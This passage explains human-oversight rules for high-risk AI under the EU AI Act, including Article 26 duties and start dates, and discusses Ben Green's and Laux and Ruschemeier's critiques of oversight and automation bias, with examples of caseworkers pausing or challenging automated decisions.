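The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. European or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

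Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). They must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

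Neither article applies to these systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets two starting dates. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products, such as medical devices. A system already in use by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

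### Whether such rules help

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies from different governments. The policies assume that people can notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but the evidence he reviewed suggested that they mostly can't. He argues that requiring human oversight can then make matters worse. It reassures the public, so a government can adopt a faulty system that it might otherwise have had to reject. It also shifts blame from the officials who chose the system to the employee who approved its output.

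The table at the start of this section gives his argument some support. An agency could truthfully report that a person had checked every decision, even though her approval lowered the error rate only from 5% to 3.7%. Telling her about automation bias may not help much either. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, point out that the duty to make overseers aware of it is hard to enforce. They also think the Act focuses too much on providers to adequately address other causes of the bias, such as people's work setting.

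Responsibility is still one reason to keep a human in the process. If an AI rejects a job applicant, she can put her side to a person with the authority to reverse the decision. This is fair to the overseer only if he has the time and knowledge to review the decision properly. Otherwise he will take the blame for errors he had no real chance of catching.

Stopping a system also takes less knowledge than correcting it. A benefits official who sees refusals triple overnight can pause the system without knowing which ones are wrong. If the refusals turn out to be justified, she has caused a delay, which is usually easier to put right than hundreds of wrongful refusals.

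Overseers may also know facts the system lacks. Suppose an AI refuses a woman's application for housing support because £3,000 appeared in her bank account. Her caseworker knows it was a loan from her sister, which she has since repaid. Even if he can't follow the system's risk calculation, his objection deserves far more weight than a general feeling that something is wrong.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its overseers can do what the policy expects of them. The public should be able to review that evidence before the agency adopts the system. The agency could gather it by mixing cases with known answers into an overseer's normal work and recording how many of the algorithm's right and wrong decisions she accepts. It could then decide whether her objections should reverse a decision or send it to a specialist. Article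 26 requires overseers to be competent but sets no minimum for how many errors they must be able to catch.
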